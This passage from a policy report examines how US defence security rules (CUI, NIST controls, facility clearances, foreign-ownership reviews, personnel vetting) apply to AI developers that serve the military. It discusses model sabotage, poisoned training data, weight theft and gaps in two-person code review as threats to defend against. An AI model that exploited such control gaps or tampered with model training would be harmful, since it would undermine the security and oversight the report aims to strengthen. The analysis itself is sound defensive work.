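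Systems stay out of scope only while the company keeps them separate. According to the University of Hawaii, an asset is out of scope if it cannot handle CUI, does not protect systems that do, and has a physical or logical barrier between it and them. A firewall can be enough, but the company must be ready to justify treating the asset as out of scope. Engineers' laptops often fall into an intermediate category of machines that could hold CUI but are kept free of it by company policy. For this category, assessors normally check the paperwork rather than the machines. Training the developer's next model on the Army's conversations would bring the whole training cluster into scope, which is a strong commercial reason not to do it.

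The release system is the most worrying entry for a military customer. Whoever controls it can deliver a tampered model to the Army without touching a protected file. SP 800-172 offers a partial remedy. The 2025 draft, by Ross and Pillitteri, lets agencies extend the enhanced requirements to components that provide "a direct attack path" to sensitive ones, for instance through a trust relationship between the two systems. A release system seems to fit that description well. But an agency would first have to invoke SP 800-172 in the contract, and the information at stake would have to belong to a critical programme or high value asset.

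Separate Department of War rules cover sabotage. When the department buys technology for intelligence, weapons or military command, senior officials can exclude a supplier because an adversary might subvert a system's design or production. They can use this power to drop a developer they distrust, but it provides no standard for securing a trusted developer's release system.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, has noticed a similar gap in conventional manufacturing. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, quotes her complaint that the certification programme never mentioned how to keep a production line resilient: "It's all about … data". Because the rules focus on data, they also leave out an AI developer's training cluster, which is its equivalent of a production line.

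### Files that nobody marked correctly

People often do not know which files are CUI, although the example assumes they do. Harper reports that Davies' office, after asking contractors for comments, acknowledged in 2026 that the Pentagon's "inconsistent" marking had caused "operational friction". Some of the errors involve marking too much. Wiley's lawyers write in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* that some agencies have been "aggressive" in their designations. A contractor can ask for a correction but has to follow the label if the agency refuses. According to Cummings, universities want the Pentagon to stop putting CUI requirements into contracts that are not expected to involve any CUI.

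Missing labels are a bigger problem for a company that runs a chatbot. A logistics officer might copy a paragraph from a marked report, without the label on the cover page, and ask the model to combine it with two other documents. The answer would have no label, but it may still be covered defense information, and the developer may not know that it is holding any. The definition includes controlled information that a contractor receives or develops while performing the contract, whether or not anyone has marked it.

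The company could treat everything in the military region as CUI and let nothing out. This is the safest reading of the rules, but it would hinder safety work as well as product development. The company's misuse investigators normally work on ordinary systems, so they could not examine suspicious conversations without moving into the enclave. Contractors have recommended that the Pentagon enforce "portion marking", in which each paragraph has its own label. That would help because the label would be more likely to be copied along with the text.

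### Could the rules cover the weights?

Better marking would not make a commercial model's weights CUI, because the company did not train them on the government's behalf; it trained them for itself, on public and company data. Covered defense information must already belong to a controlled category, such as technical information with a military application whose circulation the Pentagon restricts, even if a contractor uses it for a contract. A general-purpose model that anyone can use for a monthly fee is hard to fit into such a category. A government lawyer might still argue that the clause covers a model that answers soldiers' questions, because the definition includes material that a contractor has "used" or "stored" in support of a contract, and the Pentagon's examples of technical information include data sets and source code.

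The government could create a new CUI category for model weights, but Congress or an agency would have to act first, because every category in the National Archives' registry needs a law, regulation or policy behind it. The category would cover only weights that someone holds for the government, unless the new law also changed the basic definition of CUI. If the definition changed, every cluster storing the weights would have to meet all 110 requirements. The company would gain some useful controls, but it would also have to do a lot of labelling and disk-wiping designed for documents, and the requirements still wouldn't limit how fast someone could transfer the weights out of the building.

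A contract clause that explicitly covers model weights looks more practical. The Pentagon could require protection for any system that stores or can alter the weights of a model it buys, whether or not CUI is present, and could choose stronger controls than those in SP 800-171. But it would be hard to decide when the duty begins. Someone could sabotage a model during training, so a clause that applied only from delivery would start too late. Yet when training begins, the Pentagon may not have decided to buy the model. A workable clause would probably have to cover each successor model that the company intends to offer, and companies would argue about which models they had intended to offer.

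Such a clause would also conflict with current procurement policy. A 2025 executive order, which the Department of War cites as a basis for its July rules, would limit the FAR to provisions that are required by statute or essential to sound procurement. Supporters would therefore have a stronger case if an act of Congress backed the clause, and Section 1513 of the 2026 NDAA, which covers security for AI contractors, is a start.

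The broadest option is a duty covering the entire company. It would clearly include the release system and engineers' laptops, and it would give training methods some protection, which the other two options can do little to provide. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this kind of knowledge is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

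SP 800-171 is poorly suited to this purpose, however. It encourages companies to isolate CUI so that they do not have to raise security elsewhere beyond what their own operations need (Ross and Pillitteri 2024). Applying its requirements to a whole AI company would put sales staff under the same software restrictions as the people who can copy a frontier model, and would slow researchers who never touch the weights or a government file. A clause covering the weights and the systems that can change them would protect more of what the military cares about, with less disruption. Training methods would need separate rules.

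### How the requirements compare with RAND's levels

A clause of that kind would still need a list of controls, and officials could choose between the NIST documents and the Security Levels that RAND devised for model weights. The two are related, because both NIST documents and the 43 controls in the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues build on SP 800-53. NIST is preparing versions of SP 800-53 for AI systems. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and asked for comments by February 2026 on an outline covering the use and fine-tuning of predictive AI.

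SP 800-171 and SL3 share basic measures such as multifactor login, audit logs and tight limits on access. But SP 800-171 has no equivalent of the SL3 rule that staff may reach the weights only through a restricted interface. It requires companies to screen people before giving them access to CUI and to train staff to recognise signs of an insider threat, but this falls well short of a full insider-threat programme.

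SP 800-172 includes measures that belong in a serious defence against a foreign state, such as two-person authorisation, isolated components and regular searches for hidden intruders. If an agency selected these for the training cluster, the cluster's security would go some way beyond SL3. It would still lack the hardware limits on outgoing data and the vetting of investors that RAND places at SL4, and the fully disconnected network at SL5. The integrity checks in SP 800-172 can reveal that someone has altered a file since the company stored it, but they are much less useful if an attacker poisoned the file before the company collected it.

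RAND's levels also have gaps for a military customer, because they address the copying of weights and set no rules for the customer's information. A developer could reach SL4 and still do three things the DFARS clause forbids: keep soldiers' prompts in a badly protected log, wait a month to tell the Pentagon about a break-in, and pass Army records to a subcontractor without any security terms.

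## Facility clearances, foreign ownership and classified networks

A company that works on classified networks must follow the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM), which the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies to defence contractors. The NISPOM's rules are much stricter than those for controlled unclassified information (CUI), but they apply only where a company needs access to classified information, and an AI developer can confine that access to a small part of its business.

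### How a company gets a facility clearance

A facility clearance belongs to a company, not a building. Suppose the developer that serves the Army's logistics office now wants to offer its model on a Secret network. It cannot apply for a clearance itself. Under the federal rule *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR), a government customer or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the developer on the basis that it needs access to classified information for government work. The sponsor can act before there is a contract if bidders need classified information to prepare their bids.

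A company has 20 days from DCSA's welcome email to submit its governance papers and a certificate of its foreign interests, according to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide for contractors that draws on DCSA notices. By day 45 it must send fingerprints and requests for background investigations of its key managers. DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. A common mistake is to send a staff chart instead of an ownership chart that goes up to whoever controls the ultimate parent. An AI developer with several classes of shares and many investment funds as shareholders could easily get this wrong.

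Three officials must hold clearances: the senior management official, normally the chief executive; the facility security officer, who runs security day to day; and the official in charge of the insider-threat programme. One employee may hold more than one of these posts. DCSA also decides which other "key management personnel" need clearances, and the board formally excludes the rest from classified information.

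That category includes anyone with direct or indirect authority to influence the company's management. Jones notes that even a silent investor with a veto on the board qualifies. Some AI companies have unusual arrangements that would take time to assess. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a stock-market listing, describes a trust that generally elects a majority of the directors and whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. DCSA could reasonably ask whether those trustees are key managers.

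A developer can put its classified work in a subsidiary. DCSA examines the parent and the subsidiary separately, and if it decides that the parent also needs a clearance, the parent's must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. If it decides that the parent doesn't need one, the cleared company may be a small subsidiary that serves government customers, while the people who train the model work for the uncleared parent.

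### How long it takes, and the plan to speed it up

DCSA publishes no average processing time and tells applicants that it is "unable to provide a timeline due to many variables". It does publish figures on its caseload. Jones reports 247 pending cases for fiscal year 2025, down from earlier counts of 482 and 307, and 1,132 clearances issued that year.

The wait for managers' personal clearances gives a better idea of the delay. ClearanceJobs reported that DCSA took an average of 243 days to process Top Secret clearances. For Secret, the investigation takes 59 days on average and the decision another 117. A developer whose executives have never held clearances can therefore expect to wait many months. DCSA may grant an interim facility clearance in the meantime, but the company must first resolve any problem of foreign ownership, according to DCSA's 2021 handbook, which Jones cites.

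Start-ups face a further difficulty because they need a sponsor to learn in any detail what the military wants, but may not find one until they have won some work. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology companies, announced a plan to address this (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). The unit will name a field of technology and invite companies to submit useful information about their products, such as a roadmap. Those it selects may get a low-cost prototype contract, and the unit will put them through the clearance process. DCSA will still decide whether each company qualifies. The unit will hold the clearance on behalf of each company that does, for a fixed period that will probably be longer than a year.

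DCSA's chief operating officer, Blake Moore, told the same conference that a new process for such companies had cut the time "5-to-6X". DCSA now handles the requirements for staff and buildings at the same time and uses AI to sort cases. Without a published starting point, outsiders cannot convert the reduction into days.

The plan is for venture-backed start-ups and other small businesses. It would probably help a company that builds military software on someone else's model more than it would help OpenAI or Google.

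### Inspections after the clearance

A clearance has no expiry date, and DCSA is supposed to check on the company regularly. Jones counts 4,652 rated security reviews in fiscal 2025, with over 99% of companies judged satisfactory or better. But DCSA reaches only about 49% of the 9,370 facilities that require annual assessments. Officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that for each year a review is delayed, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities.

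About 5,000 cleared facilities, 40% of the total, keep no classified material on site, and a single DCSA centre supervises them remotely. An AI developer whose cleared engineers work only in military buildings or a cloud company's secure rooms would probably be in this group. DCSA's inspectors might then never visit the offices where the developer trains its models.

The company must also report problems itself. If it suspects that someone has lost or leaked classified information, it must investigate immediately and tell DCSA promptly once it confirms the loss or leak. A cleared defence contractor must report a cyber incident on an approved classified system immediately, but has 72 hours under the clause for unclassified systems.

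### Secure rooms

A facility clearance lets a company's employees see classified information, often on someone else's premises. The company needs a separate approval to store classified information itself. Federal storage rules let it lock Secret papers in an approved safe, but servers have to stay running, so they normally go in an "open storage area", a room secure enough to keep classified material outside a safe.

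Builders must fix the walls, floor and ceiling permanently together so that a break-in would leave visible damage. The entrance needs a solid door with an approved combination lock. Ducts and other openings larger than 96 square inches, a little bigger than a sheet of letter paper, need bars, grilles or alarms. A room holding Secret material needs either a check by a cleared employee every four hours or an alarm that guards can respond to within 30 minutes. Top Secret rooms need an alarm and a response within 15 minutes, or within five if no other layers of security surround the room.

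Intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material in rooms called SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), which must meet a stricter standard. It adds soundproofing, tight control of phones and other portable devices and, where the agency sees a risk, shielding against the faint signals electronic equipment gives off. These standards work well enough for a few racks of servers, but they offer much less protection against people who are authorised to be in the room.

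### Installing a model on an isolated network

Classified networks have no connection to the internet, so a developer has to hand over a copy of its model instead of serving it from an ordinary data centre. Typically, the developer packages the weights with the software that runs them, adds a digital signature and sends the package to the network's operator, which may be a military agency or a cloud company. The operator's staff check the signature, scan the files for malicious code, and bring the package in on a physical drive or through a device that passes data in only one direction. A government official decides whether to accept the remaining risk of running the system, as with any cloud service at Impact Level 6.

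The signature proves that the package is the one the developer sent, but neither it nor a virus scan would reveal tampering during training.

Once the model is installed on a classified network, the operator's cleared administrators may be able to copy the weights unless the developer encrypts them and controls the keys, for example by using chips that decrypt the files only while the model runs. The developer therefore has to trust another organisation's staff with its most valuable product. Still, the classified copy may well be harder to steal than the original, because a thief would have to get it past guards and past the controls on drives that leave the network.

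Once a copy of a model is on a classified network, the developer may not get it back. Drives from a classified system normally stay classified, and if the military trains the model further on secret files, officials will almost certainly treat the new weights as classified too.

Soldiers' prompts and the model's answers also stay on the classified network. Only people with the right clearance and a need to know may read them, which rules out nearly all of the developer's staff, including its usual misuse investigators. The developer can either have cleared employees review the logs, if the customer agrees, or rely on the customer to check the customer's own conduct.

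Updates go through the same transfer and review as the first copy. A developer can replace its public model overnight, but soldiers may be using a version several months old, with faults that the developer has already fixed elsewhere. One advantage of the delay is that an intruder in the developer's release system cannot change the military's copy at once. According to *Harden It or Ship It?*, a summary by the law firm Ward & Berry, the June 2026 presidential memorandum NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a national security AI system, or materially modify it without federal knowledge and approval.

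The contract can determine whether the developer needs a facility clearance. A developer that is the prime contractor needs one even when only its subcontractors have access to classified information. If it instead sells a finished model to a cleared cloud company and never sends anyone onto the network, it has no such access and apparently needs no clearance. DCSA would then not examine its managers or owners, even though its model would be in use on a Secret network.

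### Foreign ownership and its remedies

A company that needs a clearance must show that no foreign interest has too much power over it. eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* defines a US company as under FOCI when a foreign interest can direct its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm work on a classified contract. This power may be indirect and may come from a contract as well as from shares.

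The definition sets no minimum foreign stake. Under the NISPOM text on eCFR, officials weigh the size of the stake, the sensitivity of the information, the investor's links to a foreign government, and that country's record of espionage against the United States and security agreements with it. They also consider whether the company has broken export rules. A 5% stake in one company could therefore matter more than a 20% stake in another.

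If DCSA finds FOCI, the company can usually still get a clearance by limiting the foreign owner's role. The remedies in DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* range from a written promise by the board to removing almost all of the owner's control.

| Remedy | When DCSA may accept it | What happens to the foreign owner |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner cannot appoint a director. DCSA's example is a British national with 10% of the votes | Keeps its shares and votes. The board certifies every year that the owner has no access to classified information |
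| Security control agreement | The owner can appoint a director but does not control the company. DCSA's example is a Danish corporation with 25% | Keeps its seat. At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
| Special security agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | Keeps a minority of board seats and a voice in the business. Three cleared outside directors monitor its decisions |
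| Proxy agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | Gives its voting rights to three cleared US citizens, whom the government approves |
| Voting trust | The owner effectively controls the company | Transfers legal title to its shares as well as the votes |

Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the owner still receives the profits and must approve a few fundamental decisions, such as a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of most of the company's assets. It has no say in ordinary business. Because the owner's control is so limited, the company can work with any classified information that its clearance allows. Under a special security agreement, officials may first have to decide that giving the company Top Secret and certain other highly restricted information is consistent with the national interest.

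All the remedies except a board resolution require a permanent government security committee of cleared directors. The company also needs a plan to keep foreign visitors and staff away from material they are not allowed to see, and a plan to separate its email and networks from its owner's. The company and its owner generally cannot share an address. DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year. The special security, proxy and voting-trust agreements expire after five years.

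Foreign lenders and customers can influence a company without owning shares in it. In that case, DCSA may ask the company to change a loan agreement, depend less on foreign income, or separate the part of the business that does classified work.

### A developer with Gulf investors

Anthropic is a useful case because it has published a lot about its ownership, although the Pentagon has been replacing its models on classified networks. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google held 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Both shareholders are American, and their Anthropic shares carry no votes.

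The Gulf stakes are much smaller but belong to governments. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had put more money into Anthropic and owned stakes in OpenAI and xAI. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Qatar's sovereign fund invested in three successive Anthropic funding rounds, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

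*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) puts MGX's gain on its Anthropic investment at $20 billion. That is about 1.3% of the $1.5 trillion valuation at the listing, so the whole stake is probably a low single-digit percentage. Even if all of MGX's shares can vote, the fund has little formal power, because a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and the trust chooses most of the board. On shareholdings alone, DCSA would probably find no FOCI or accept a board resolution.

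If the fund gained the right to appoint a director, the company would need a security control agreement. If the fund gained effective control, either the company would need a special security agreement or the fund would have to give up its voting rights. No Gulf fund is close to effective control of Anthropic.

Commercial ties deserve more attention than the shares. Varghese reports that MGX has also invested in data centres that supply computing power. A developer that rented much of its computing power from a foreign government's fund and hoped for more investment might give weight to the fund's wishes even if the fund had few votes. DCSA can consider such contracts, but their influence is much harder to measure than a shareholding, and it would be hard to reduce if the developer could not find the same computing power elsewhere.

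FOCI remedies also leave the commercial AI model largely unprotected. They keep a foreign owner from accessing classified information and export-controlled technology. If an unreleased model falls into neither category, the company may show it to an investor without breaking its agreement with DCSA. RAND's SL4, which includes investor vetting, addresses that risk more directly.

### The proposal to check more contractors

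Reviews of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) apply mainly to companies that need clearances. Congress decided to extend them beyond those companies in Section 847 of the 2020 National Defense Authorization Act, but nearly seven years later the Pentagon was still writing the contract clause. It published a draft in May 2026, and Butzel's *Analyzing DoD's Proposal to Require Extensive FOCI Disclosures and Mitigation Measures* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 21 July, after the comment period had closed. Covington, in *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026), expected a final rule by the end of the year.

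Under the draft in the Federal Register (2026), companies seeking Pentagon contracts above $5 million would have to disclose their owners and foreign ties to DCSA, even for unclassified work. A contracting officer could not make an award until DCSA's system listed the company as eligible. If officials found a reducible risk, the company would have 90 days from the award to reduce it.

AI developers might avoid most of this. The draft exempts commercial products and services unless a senior official decides that a particular contract endangers national security because of sensitive data, systems or processes. As of May, the Pentagon had not said who that official would be. The clause would also not apply automatically to "other transaction" agreements like OpenAI's 2025 award. The exemption seems to conflict with the Pentagon's reasoning in the draft that the risk comes from who owns a company,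 not necessarily from what it sells.

DCSA's capacity is another problem, because it already struggles to make its annual visits to facilities in the clearance programme. The Pentagon estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, about three times the number of facilities in the programme. It started with the 3,774 firms that win such contracts in an average year, assumed two bidders for each award and multiplied by five to account for subcontractors. PSC, an association of government contractors, warned that the rule could delay purchases and create barriers for subcontractors, and asked for clear deadlines for DCSA's reviews.

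### From the server room to the training cluster

Neither DCSA nor the secure-room standards have any role at the developer's training cluster, where the original weights stay.

The first obstacle to extending facility clearances to AI training clusters is legal. A company gets a clearance because it needs access to classified information, and training a model on public and licensed data doesn't require any. The government could classify the weights, as Arnold proposed for the most dangerous models, but the company could then no longer sell the model to the public. A contract clause covering the weights would let the company keep selling it.

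Frontier training sites would be hard to adapt. A site can fill several large halls and draw hundreds of megawatts, with many openings for cables, air and cooling water. Electricians and chip suppliers' technicians come and go constantly, and each would need a clearance or an escort. If another company owns the site, the government would need to examine that company's managers and investors too. The NISPOM also requires a cleared company to be in the United States or its territories, so a foreign subsidiary running a training site in the Gulf could not qualify.

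Researchers would notice the isolated network more than the other requirements, because every software package and data set would have to enter through a checkpoint. Isolation would make the original weights much harder to steal, and the release system could sit on the same network. Poisoned training data could still get through the checkpoint.

A developer could instead apply the secure-room standards to the servers that store finished weights and to the release system, and exempt ordinary research. This would cost far less and would make it harder to steal or swap a finished model. It would not protect a model during training, which the "weight enclaves" in the draft SL5 standard are meant to do.

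### Government plans for high-security computing

The government may help to build such sites. NSPM-11 gave the president's science adviser and budget office 90 days, until early September 2026, to draw up a roadmap for access to advanced computing, including high-security AI computing facilities. Ward & Berry take this as a sign of future investment, though a roadmap does not itself fund construction. Defence, energy and intelligence agencies had 120 days to form security partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships are to include help with hardening data centres and vetting staff, and joint exercises in which testers attack a company's systems.

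A purpose-built site would avoid converting an existing one, and several developers could share the cost of its guards and cleared technicians. But they would have to work next to competitors, and the government might control entry to the site. Some companies would worry that officials could delay their access or examine more of their research than they had agreed to.

The value of such a site would depend on which models developers trained there. If they used it only to adapt finished models to secret data, it would protect the adapted versions but not the originals. If a company trained its main model there, it would have to take the weights out again to serve the public, and thieves could then target the commercial copies. The case for such a site is strongest for models that a company has not yet released, or that it keeps for its own research, like Anthropic's "Model 2", because the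 company can leave those weights inside without giving up any customers.

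## Vetting staff and guarding against insiders

Guards and disconnected networks do little to stop insiders who already have access. To protect classified information from them, the US government relies on personal security clearances and on a programme at each cleared company to spot employees who may steal, leak or sabotage. Both cover people who work with classified information, but most of the people who could copy or alter an AI developer's commercial model never work with it.

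### How a person gets a clearance

A clearance is the government's decision that it can trust someone with classified information up to a given level. People cannot apply on their own; a federal agency or an approved contractor must sponsor them for a job that requires a clearance, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*. Under the NISPOM, companies must sponsor only as many people as the work needs and must not build up a reserve of cleared staff. Applicants must be US citizens, although in rare cases the government gives a foreigner with a scarce skill a "limited access authorization", which does not extend to Top Secret.

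The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, for Top Secret, also interview the applicant and people who know them. Officials called adjudicators then apply 13 guidelines:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and preference for another country
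- money, alcohol, drugs, crime, sexual behaviour and psychological conditions
- personal conduct (above all honesty), outside activities, the handling of protected information and the use of computers

Few facts disqualify an applicant automatically. Adjudicators consider how serious and recent a problem is and whether the applicant admitted it, but they must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. Foreign influence would probably cause AI researchers the most trouble. A naturalised citizen with parents in Shanghai may be entirely loyal, but a foreign government could threaten the parents.

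Official figures on waiting times differ because they measure different things. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 60 days for the category that includes Top Secret and 40 days for the one that includes Secret, but it counts only the investigation and only the fastest 90% of cases. The whole process takes an average of 243 days for contractors' Top Secret clearances, and ClearanceJobs reports that adjudicators take 126 of those days to reach a decision. Employers should plan around the longer figure, although many people can start work earlier on a preliminary decision. The backlog of investigations also grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the summer.

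Someone who already holds a clearance needs only about two days to get approval to move to another Pentagon employer. A developer that needs cleared staff quickly therefore has a good reason to hire former intelligence officers, though few of them can train a frontier model.

Investigators used to re-examine clearance holders every few years. In the early 2020s the government largely replaced these reviews with continuous vetting, in which automated checks of official records raise alerts and security staff decide whether to follow them up. About 984,000 of the people enrolled work in industry, according to ClearanceJobs. An unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new contract, and the number of alerts awaiting investigation tripled to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. Because the checks rely on official records, they may pick up an engineer's arrest but will not show that the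 engineer is copying files at work.

### What cleared companies must do about insiders

Companies have to look for signs of insider threats themselves. DCSA's *Insider Threat* traces the requirement to the 2013 shooting at the Washington Navy Yard, where a contractor's employee with a Secret clearance killed 12 people. His employers and the authorities had each seen warning signs, but nobody had put them together.

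Under eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, a company must "gather, integrate, and report" information about possible insider threats. The senior official in charge of the insider-threat programme needs to see records that departments do not usually share, such as complaints to human resources, door logs and records of unusual downloads. Related companies may share one official. Cleared employees receive training when they start and refresher courses afterwards. The company must also monitor what users do on every classified computer system, which the nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists among the minimum standards.

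The company reports relevant and credible information about cleared employees to the government, including anything under the 13 guidelines that suggests a threat (Squire Patton Boggs, 2016). Federal investigators can ask for personnel files and interview employees in private. The company inspects its own programme once a year, and its senior manager certifies in writing that the company has corrected any problems.

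Suppose a developer has 40 cleared engineers in a subsidiary that serves the Pentagon. The insider-threat programme must cover those engineers and their classified systems, but the NISPOM doesn't require anyone to detect an uncleared researcher at the parent company downloading weights from the training cluster. The programme is also poorly suited to catching wrongdoing by senior management, because the senior manager appoints the official who runs it. To follow Anthropic's recommendation that developers guard against unauthorised changes by their own chief executives, a developer would need someone who reports to the board or to an outsider.

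### Which employees, and what kind of vetting

Access is a better guide than job title to who needs vetting. The most sensitive employees are those who can copy the full weights or change training code or data, and the administrators who run the clusters, who can often give themselves either kind of access. A careful company would also vet the engineers who release finished models and anyone who can switch off the logs. Many researchers only send a model questions through an internal interface, so they could go without vetting.

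The government could ask for clearances for all technical staff, ask for them only for this smaller group, or leave vetting to the company.

| Design | What it would achieve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clearances for all technical staff | Government checks on people who know the training methods as well as those who can reach the weights | Shuts out nearly all non-citizens and delays many hires by months |
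| Clearances for a small group | Government checks on the people who can do the most damage to a model | Leaves out most people who know the methods; a few cleared engineers may become a bottleneck |
| Company vetting without clearances | Quick checks on staff of any nationality | The company cannot search the government's intelligence files |

Both designs that use clearances face the same legal obstacle as facility clearances for training clusters, because training a commercial model requires no classified information. Officials could get round the obstacle by giving the small group classified briefings on how foreign spies attack AI companies. The briefings would be useful, but Congress could solve the problem more directly by creating a separate check.

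US nuclear power stations vet their workers without requiring a security clearance or US citizenship. Before workers can enter the protected areas unescorted, the operator verifies their identity and work history, obtains an FBI criminal-records check and arranges a psychological assessment. Supervisors then watch for changes in behaviour. A similar scheme for people who can access model weights would be stricter than ordinary company vetting without excluding foreign staff.

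AI companies have been building their own defences. According to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in the first ten and a half months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", while Meta keeps its most advanced AI group in a building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic has also disclosed that people have applied for jobs there under false identities.

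Outsiders cannot judge how good this vetting is, because no agency inspects it. Private investigators can confirm that a degree is real, but they may not know that an applicant's former supervisor works for a foreign intelligence service. The security partnerships that NSPM-11 ordered could help if agencies warn companies about such ties. A Senate bill would also have the National Security Agency (NSA) recommend ways for AI developers to vet staff, MeriTalk reported.

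Clearances do not rule out insider threats either. Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance when he copied a huge number of NSA files in 2013. Clearing only a small group and having the company vet everyone else looks like the best use of clearances, but only if the company also limits what cleared people can do alone.

### Making each person less dangerous

Suppose that one employee in a thousand would copy a model's weights for a foreign government. If 300 people can each do it alone, the chance that at least one of them would is about 26%. Cutting the number of people with access to 20 reduces the chance to about 2%. If the system also requires two people to act together, the thief needs an accomplice, and the chance that a group of 20 contains two such people is roughly 1 in 5,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the presence of one traitor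 doesn't make another more likely. In practice, a spy agency that had recruited one engineer would probably ask them to suggest another. Even so, limiting access and requiring a second person can reduce the risk more than any plausible improvement in background checks.

Under the two-party control that Anthropic proposed in 2023, an engineer who wants to change the training code submits the change with a reason, and a colleague reads and approves it. The cluster runs only code that both have approved, and the log records who approved it. Requests to open the weights also need a colleague's approval. If staff can use the model only through an interface that returns answers and not files, as RAND recommends at SL3, most work doesn't require such a request.

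The weak point of two-person approval is the second person's attention. Someone who receives forty requests a day is likely to stop reading them closely, and a saboteur can hide a harmful change in a long, tedious file. AI agents now write much of the code, and an engineer might let an agent review it too, leaving only one human involved. Administrators who can change the approval system need the same restrictions as everyone else.

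Technical limits do much less to protect knowledge, because an engineer who understands a new training method can describe it to someone else. A prosecution involving an OpenAI engineer concerns this kind of loss. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company since July 2025, with trying to intercept conversations. According to the complaint, cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. OpenAI found the device about two days after someone had installed it. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) wanted tighter limits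 on what employees can access. In this case, that might have meant a better lock on the conference room and a sweep for recording devices before important meetings.

### How many researchers are foreign

The developers do not appear to publish their employees' nationalities, so the best figures come from academic papers. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) used a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, 11% in India and 11% in Europe.

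A first degree is only a rough sign of nationality. Some of these researchers have since become citizens, and the sample includes professors as well as company staff. The share that a citizenship rule would exclude is therefore probably well below two-thirds, but could still be large. Other figures suggest that the industry depends heavily on immigrants. Of 42 leading American AI start-ups, 25 had at least one immigrant founder, according to Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025).

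A citizenship rule for all technical staff would stop a developer from hiring many of the people it most wants, and most of them could not become citizens quickly. A permanent resident normally has to wait five years to apply for citizenship, and people born in India or China may wait many years just for permanent residence. Companies with no government work could still hire them. If the rule covered only twenty or thirty posts, the developer could usually fill them with citizens, though the rule would sometimes bar its best engineer from helping to fix a failing training run.

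### What the law allows

A company cannot simply adopt a citizens-only policy. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to reject people because of their citizenship status. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas. The ban does not apply where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship.

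An AI developer can require citizenship for a job that needs a clearance. It would probably break the law if it chose on its own to hire only citizens for its commercial training team, but the same policy could be lawful if a Pentagon contract required it. The Civil Rights Act separately bans discrimination by national origin, so a company that rejected only Chinese applicants would be taking a serious legal risk even if they all needed visas.

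Export rules restrict what foreign employees may see after they are hired. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague at the next desk, the rules treat this as an export to the colleague's country, and the company may need a licence. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum do not count as foreign for this purpose. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that it had wrongly used export rules to justify turning away refugees and people with asylum. The department dropped the case in 2025.

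Much ordinary AI research falls outside these controls, but that can change suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had long advised that using software remotely was not an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the order's breadth unprecedented.

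For two weeks, some of the people who had built the models needed a licence to use them. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5. The Commerce Department withdrew the whole order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*).

### The dispute over foreign researchers

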